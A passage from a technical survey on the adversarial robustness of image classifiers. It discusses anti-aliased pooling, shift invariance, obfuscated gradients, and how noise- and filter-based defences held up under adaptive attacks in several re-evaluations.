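| ResNet-18 | 21.1% ± 14.9 | 32.2% ± 0.7 | 32.7% ± 0.6 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 23.4% ± 16.4 | 29.7% ± 11.8 | 37.6% ± 0.2 |
| PreAct-ResNet-18 | 32.5% ± 0.4 | 33.2% ± 0.2 | 33.2% ± 0.1 |

The large standard deviations suggest that some runs collapsed and others did not. For ResNet-18 with the usual downsampling, two runs at about 32% and one near zero would give these figures. PreAct-ResNet-18 did not collapse, although the same design had fallen to 0.2% in the earlier experiments. Aliasing in the downsampling layers therefore does not always lead to collapse.

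FLC pooling also seems to have failed in one of its runs with Wide-ResNet-50-2, since two runs at about 38% and one at 13% would explain its result. If so, a network can lose much of its robustness without any aliasing in its pooling layers, although the ReLUs may still have caused some aliasing. The stable results for ASAP could mean that ringing matters too, but three runs are too few to tell.

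Even if FLC pooling improved robustness in every test, that would not show why it works. When a layer halves the grid, waves above the new grid's frequency limit can reach the next layer only through aliasing. Removing the aliasing therefore also removes this fine detail, and the benefit might come from losing the detail rather than from representing the rest correctly. A network that never shrinks its grid could help separate these explanations, because it can use fine detail without subsampling it.

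### How shift invariance can reduce robustness

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) tests some networks that come close to this design. They slide their kernels with a stride of 1 and average over the whole grid only at the end. These networks were still less robust than fully connected networks, which have a separate weight for every pixel, so a convolutional network can be fragile even without subsampling.

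Singla and colleagues attribute the difference to shift invariance, which means giving an image the same label wherever its content appears. They count pixels that leave one edge as re-entering at the opposite edge, so an image with d pixels in a row has d shifted copies. For a linear classifier with weights w, the average score over all these copies is

(sum of the weights) · (sum of the pixels) / d.

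If a linear classifier scores every shifted copy of one image above zero and every shifted copy of another below zero, it must also score the average of the first image's copies above zero and the average of the second's below zero. This is possible only if the two images differ in average brightness, so a shift-invariant linear classifier cannot use any other difference between them.

Their simplest example has two images, one with a white dot (+1) and one with a black dot (−1) on a grey background (0). An unrestricted linear classifier can compare the images at the dot, so an attacker needs a change of length 1 to reach the boundary. If the classifier is shift-invariant, the attacker only has to bring the average brightness to zero by subtracting 1/d from every pixel of the white-dot image. The length of this change is

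√d · (1/d) = 1/√d,

or about 0.036 for an image of 28 × 28 pixels. Singla and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide two-layer convolutional network with averaging at the end has the same boundary under certain assumptions. Trained networks of ordinary size followed the prediction closely.

The best evidence from real images is an experiment on handwritten digits that changed only the padding, the border added around the image to give the kernel room to move. With no padding, a kernel as large as the image has only one position, so the network is equivalent to a fully connected one. As the padding grew from 0 to 28 pixels, the share of images that kept their label after a random shift rose from 18% to 98%, and robustness to ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks fell.

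Among larger networks, those that were less consistent under shifts were also more robust to attack, but this is weaker evidence because the networks differ in many other ways. On ImageNet, AlexNet gave shifted copies the same label 78% of the time, compared with more than 85% for the other convolutional networks, and it was the most robust. Two vision transformers gave the same label 78% and 84% of the time and were more robust than two ResNets, which did so 87% and 88% of the time. Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, argue that the shift symmetry of convolutional networks, combined with small kernels, favours high-frequency adversarial examples.

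The effect also depends on the data. Singla and colleagues made two artificial datasets with 2,000 values per example. In one, each class contained 50 random, mutually perpendicular patterns. Their shifted copies point in many new directions, and a shift-invariant network has to label them all correctly. The convolutional network was less robust on this dataset. Adversarial changes had an average length of 0.033 for it and 0.113 for the fully connected network. In the other, the classes consisted of waves with different frequencies. Shifting a wave adds no new directions, because the result is still a mixture of the sine and cosine at the same frequency. Here the convolutional network was more robust, with an average length of 0.272 compared with 0.129.

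Anti-aliasing can increase both shift invariance and robustness. In PreAct-ResNet-18 without adversarial training, FLC pooling raised consistency under shifts on CIFAR-10 from 86.5% to 94.5% and accuracy under the ℓ2 attack from 6.7% to 11.3%. If the greater consistency harmed robustness, the filter's benefit must have outweighed that harm, at least for the attacks in that test.

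## How noise and pooling defences fare against attacks designed for them

Researchers tested the anti-aliased networks with PGD and AutoAttack, standard attacks that work the same way against every defence. Defences based on noise or filtering have often done well against standard attacks and then failed against adaptive ones, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. In such cases, harmful changes to the image still existed within the budget, but the standard attack could not find them.

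### How a defence can hide errors without removing them

PGD follows gradients, so it can fail when they are wrong or missing, even if there is an adversarial example nearby. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways defences cause this problem. Some include a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding. Some add randomness, so every run gives a different gradient. Others use a long chain of computations, in which gradients shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large.

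Suppose the loss rises with a pixel's value at an average slope of 1, but the defence's noise makes the slope vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5. PGD uses only the sign of the slope, and a single run gives the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging the slope over 100 runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.5 and gives the right sign 98% of the time. Averaging gradients over the defence's randomness is called expectation over transformation (EoT). It makes a harmful change to the image easier to find without making that change more harmful.

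Rounding hides gradients in a different way. If a defence reduces the 256 brightness levels to 8, each new level covers 32 old ones. A tiny change leaves most rounded values unchanged, so the gradient is zero. But changing every pixel by 8 steps pushes about a quarter of them into the next level, which changes each of those by 32 steps. The average change per pixel is still 8 steps, so rounding has not reduced the perturbation.

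Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference and found that seven relied on such gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially. One defence, which randomly resized and padded ImageNet photographs, fell from 32.8% accuracy under its designers' strongest attack to 0% under an attack that averaged over the randomness. Accuracy also fell to 0% for a defence that randomly switched off activations, tested on CIFAR-10, and for a set of image transformations that included JPEG compression. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255, close to its original result.

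### What a fair test requires

A fair test states the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows. Athalye and colleagues assumed in their tests that the attacker knows the network's weights and how the defence generates its noise, but not the random values it will draw. They reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing time, because a defence that merely makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one is no more robust.

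Testers should design the attack after the defence is final, and redesign it if the defence changes. They should also run several attacks and count an image as safe only if all of them fail. If one attack fools the network on 40% of images and a second fools it on a different 40%, accuracy is 60% under either attack alone, but 20% when the attacker can choose between them for each image.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of obfuscated gradients:

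- Single-step attacks work better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks that cannot see inside the network work better than attacks that can.
- An attack with an unlimited budget sometimes fails.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make attacks more successful.

They warned that the list might not cover every case, but many researchers later treated it as a checklist and considered passing it enough to show that a defence was sound.

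### Noise inside the network

*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) proposed an early defence that adds noise layers to a network and combines the predictions of many runs. Combining 50 runs was about 8 percentage points more accurate than a single run against weak attacks, but less accurate against strong ones, probably because most runs then made the same mistake.

A later method, parametric noise injection, learns how much noise to add to a network's weights or activations during adversarial training. It showed none of the five warning signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, tested it with a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes. They used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and their stronger attack averaged each gradient over 25 noise samples:

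| Network | Clean | PGD | PGD with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 78.1% | 50.9% | – |
| With noise in the weights | 82.0% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| With noise in the activations | 82.1% | 55.1% | 42.6% |

The first network has no noise to average over, so its 50.9% is the right comparison for the last column. The noise appeared to add 4 to 10 points of robustness but actually reduced it by 6 to 8. In a vision transformer with noise in fewer layers, an apparent gain of about 4 points was actually a loss of about 1.

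The noise may have weakened adversarial training, because the training attacks also had to work with noisy gradients. Athalye and colleagues gave a similar explanation for a defence that re-encodes pixel values. Combined with adversarial training, that defence kept only 30% accuracy under their attack, much less than adversarial training alone. Training against weaker attacks would also explain why the noisy networks were more accurate on clean images.

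### Noise shaped by the attack

In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) asked whether noise works better when it is strongest in the directions that attacks exploit. They used a small network with three convolutional layers, max pooling and three fully connected layers, and images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

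1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. Attack the training images and record how each attack changes the activations of one layer, by default the second convolutional layer.
3. Add Gaussian noise to that layer, with the same pattern of variances and correlations as those changes.
4. Freeze the weights up to that layer and retrain the later layers on clean images.

The least-squares formula for noise training shows why the shape of the noise should matter. If a standardized, uncorrelated activation has usefulness ρ and the noise adds variance c to it, its weight becomes ρ/(1 + c). Suppose an attack changes one activation a lot and another very little. Noise with a variance of 2 in both reduces both weights to a third. Noise with variances of 3.9 and 0.1 has the same average strength, but it reduces the first weight to a fifth and the second only to 91%.

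At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shaped noise gave much higher accuracy than equally strong noise without structure:

| Attack | Shaped noise | Equal, independent noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 33% | 4% | 0% |
| PGD | 35% | 9% | 0% |
| Single-step attack | 50% | 35% | 16% |
| Square attack (uses no gradients) | 75% | 59% | 6% |

Preble and colleagues shaped the noise without knowledge of the attack by measuring how activations changed under ordinary Gaussian noise in the images. This worked about as well against gradient-based attacks as shaping the noise with knowledge of the attack. The result fits the linear theory, in which both Gaussian noise and an ℓ2 attack affect a feature in proportion to its fragility.

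The attacks had access to the noisy network, but Preble and colleagues do not describe averaging over its noise. Averaging made attacks on parametric noise injection more effective, so these accuracies may be too high. The comparison between noise shapes is more informative than the accuracies themselves, though shaped noise could obscure gradients more than unstructured noise does. The Square attack avoids this problem because it doesn't use gradients, and shaped noise had a smaller advantage against it.

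Adversarial training did better than shaped noise even in these tests. Against PGD with a budget of 0.1, it gave 74% accuracy, compared with 57%. Stronger noise also lowered accuracy on clean images. Preble and colleagues present shaped noise as a proof of concept, motivated by the variable responses of neurons in the brain.

### Noisy copies at several resolutions

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) combines noise with a form of pooling. Its defence makes four copies of each CIFAR-10 image, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide. It adds noise to each copy, enlarges the copy to the original size and adds noise again. It also shifts the copies at random and slightly changes their contrast and colour. The network receives the four copies as one image with 12 colour channels instead of 3.

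Adding noise after shrinking an image can help against an ℓ∞ attack that average pooling alone would not weaken. Suppose the attacker changes every value by 8/255, in a pattern smooth enough for average pooling to preserve. In the full-size copy, the change has an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, about 17 times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction (σ = 0.1). The smallest copy has 48 values, so the norm is 0.22, about twice the noise's standard deviation. The protection is limited because the network also sees the full-size copy, and the smallest copy contains little information about the label.

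The defence also uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a linear classifier on the activations of each layer and found that standard attacks on the final layer fooled only the last few. They therefore combined the layers' predictions with a rule called CrossMax, designed to keep any one layer from dominating:

1. For each layer, subtract its highest class score from all its scores.
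2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. Give each class its third-highest score across the layers, and return the class with the highest result.

Suppose four layers give "dog" 2 points more than "cat", and an attack makes a fifth layer give "cat" 20 points more than "dog". Averaging the scores puts "cat" ahead by 2.4 points. With CrossMax, the third-highest score is 0 for "dog" and −2 for "cat", so "dog" wins. But picking one layer's score also makes the gradient a poor guide for the attack, because the gradient mostly shows how to change that layer, and a different layer may supply the score after the next step.

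Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, without adversarial training. The best entries at the time on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, had 73.7% and 42.7%. On CIFAR-10, the noisy copies alone gave about 41%, combining the layers raised this to 53%, and combining three such networks raised it to about 72%. Attacks on the network also produced recognisable features of the target class, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan took as further evidence that it processed images more as people do.

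### The independent re-evaluation

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its released code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset. They used the same budget of 8/255 and made the attack stronger in stages:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
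| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD computed with averaged layers instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, also averaging over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further standard improvements | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of two adaptive attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10, 21 points, came from computing the attack without CrossMax and then testing the resulting images on the full defence. These images were more effective than images computed with CrossMax in place. They should have been less effective if CrossMax had made the network's predictions robust, so CrossMax had been hiding the gradient.

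Two existing checks would have revealed the problem earlier. The first was a plot of the loss around an image, where the randomness produced sharp spikes that would trap a gradient-based search. For the second, the testers retrained the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and the original attack found one for only 60% of the images.

With only 100 images, the margin of error at 11% accuracy is about 6 points either way, too small to affect the conclusion. But Zhang and colleagues did not test the larger combination of networks behind the 72% claim, because its code and weights were not public. The defence still kept about 11% accuracy at this budget, where an ordinary network has almost none. That is roughly a quarter of what the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues kept under a 20-step PGD attack.

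The first version of the re-evaluation also contained an error. It reported almost no robustness, but its attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured each round's change from the previous round's result instead of from the original image. Fort (2025) explained in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the total change could therefore reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged and corrected the mistake, and the table gives the corrected results. They now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

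Fort also reported a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence, under adaptive attacks that stayed within the budget. This is higher than the 13.6% in the re-evaluation but less than half the accuracy originally claimed.

Another of his objections to the test was that if an attack changes what people see, the network's new answer may not be a mistake. At a lecture, he showed two successfully attacked images and a short list of classes to choose from, and the audience mostly agreed with the network's new answers. They thought one image of a house looked like a road. However, two images and a short list are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations looked meaningful.

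### Noise followed by an edge-preserving filter

In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) add Gaussian noise with σ of about 0.18 to each image and then smooth it repeatedly with a bilateral filter, during both training and use. The filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving less weight to those that are further away or differ more in brightness.

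A pixel of brightness 61 might have neighbours of brightness 59 and 19. With the setting that Stalder and colleagues use for most of their filters, the first neighbour keeps 99% of the weight its distance would give it, because its brightness differs from the pixel's by only 2. The second differs by 42 and keeps less than 1%. The filter therefore smooths faint texture but keeps edges. Like average pooling, it does little against a smooth change in brightness.

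Stalder and colleagues argue that noise and filters stop different attacks. Noise helps when the wrongly classified region near an image is thin, because a random shift usually moves an attacked image out of it. A filter helps when this region lies far from the clean image, because filtering moves the attacked image back towards the clean one. They assume an ideal filter that leaves clean images unchanged and shrinks every deviation from them, but real filters do neither. They also describe their inferences about the shape of these regions as untested.

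They first trained a small network, EfficientNet-B0, on CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞ budget was about 8/255 and the ℓ2 budget 0.51:

| Training and preprocessing | Clean | APGD, ℓ∞ | PGD with averaging, ℓ∞ | APGD, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 10 filters | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 11.9% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% | 49.6% |
| Noise, then 10 filters | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% | 58.5% |
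| Noise, then 10 filters in training and 50 in use | 67.4% | 47.3% | 30.8% | 65.1% |
| Fast adversarial training | 71.0% | 48.1% | 40.3% | 58.6% |

Filters alone gave almost no protection against ℓ∞ attacks. Adding them to noise raised accuracy under the averaging attack by 7 points, so the combination did better than the sum of the separate gains. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, though, noise alone did about as well as the combination.

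The averaging attack used only two noise samples per step, while Zhang and colleagues found that attacks kept improving up to about 100. It still nearly halved the accuracy of the network with noise and 10 filters, although part of the drop may be because it took 50 steps, compared with APGD's 10. The gain from using 50 filters instead of 10 also needs checking, because a long chain of filters can weaken both the perturbations and the gradients that attacks rely on.

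### Comparison with the best adversarially trained networks

Stalder and colleagues also combined their preprocessing with adversarial training in much larger networks. They compared the results with RobustBench figures for CIFAR-10, again at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. WRN stands for wide residual network, and the extra training images came from a diffusion model:

| Network | Extra images | Clean | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with averaging |
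|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 90.1% | 64.4% | – |
| WRN-28-10, noise and filters | 20 million | 90.5% | 73.1% | 70.9% |
| WRN-82-12 | 150 million | 93.0% | 71.4% | – |
| WRN-82-12, noise and filters | 50 million | 90.1% | 74.3% | 73.0% |
| WRN-94-16, best without postprocessing | 500 million | 93.7% | 73.7% | – |

In June 2026, Stalder and colleagues claimed to beat the best adversarially trained network without postprocessing by 0.6 points. That lead depends on the standard version of AutoAttack, which does not average over noise. When the attack averages over noise, their best network scores 73.0%, below the 73.7% of the network without noise. It also loses more than 3 points on clean images.

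The efficiency claim is stronger because their network is about half the size of the leading one and was trained on a tenth as many extra images. Noise and filters also raised WRN-28-10's accuracy by 6.5 points, even with averaging. But their networks without preprocessing scored somewhat lower than the published versions, which may exaggerate this gain.

Stalder and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that leaves out the noise and computes the perturbation from the filtered image alone. The attack assumes that this image is the average output of the preprocessing, which is only approximately true. A bilateral filter is nonlinear, so averaging filtered noisy images gives a different result from filtering the clean image.

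The preprocessing still improved accuracy by at least 5.5 points at the standard budgets under every attack Stalder and colleagues tried on the large networks, including the adaptive one. However, the adaptive attack was not very strong. On the ImageNet subset, it left an undefended network with 16.1% accuracy, compared with 10.9% under ordinary APGD. Stalder and colleagues suspect that hidden gradients explain part of the gain against ℓ2 attacks and large perturbations, because the gain at large perturbations was smaller under their adaptive attack.

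None of the noise or filtering defences covered here clearly beats the best adversarial training when the attack accounts for the noise. Randomized smoothing avoids uncertainty about untested attacks because its certificates cover every attack within the certified radius.

### Testing which features the defended network uses

A network can become more accurate under attack without relying less on non-robust features. The attack may have failed to find a change to the image that would fool the network, or the defence may have removed accidental weaknesses unrelated to useful features. Popovic and colleagues found that injected noise raised clean accuracy and lowered accuracy under the averaging attack. A network that relied more on non-robust features would show this pattern, but the result does not show which features the network used.

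The D_det training set of Ilyas and colleagues allows a more direct test, because its perturbations and visible shapes indicate different classes. If a network trained on it with noise or pooling ignores non-robust features, it should learn to match the shapes to their shifted labels, and so do badly on ordinary photographs with true labels.

The earlier example with two made-up features gives an idea of what to expect from noise. Suppose we attack every image with ε = 0.5, give it the opposite label and train a new least-squares classifier on the results. We then test it on unaltered images with their true labels, again assuming normally distributed margins:

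| Training noise σ | Weight of robust feature | Weight of fragile feature | Accuracy with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 72% |
| 0.5 | −0.71 | 0.05 | 12% |

Without noise, the classifier learns the true classes almost entirely from the fragile feature. With noise, it learns the robust feature with the wrong sign, so its accuracy falls far below the 50% expected from guessing. A low score could also mean that the network learned nothing, so the test should also measure accuracy with the shifted labels, which would be 88% here.

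If the perturbations cancel within each average-pooling window, the network cannot learn from them. The perturbations that Yin and colleagues measured covered all frequencies, so pooling the pixels should remove only part of the information. Popovic, Preble, Stalder and their colleagues measured accuracy under attack, not whether a network could learn from the perturbations, so their results do not establish how much the defences changed the features that the networks use.
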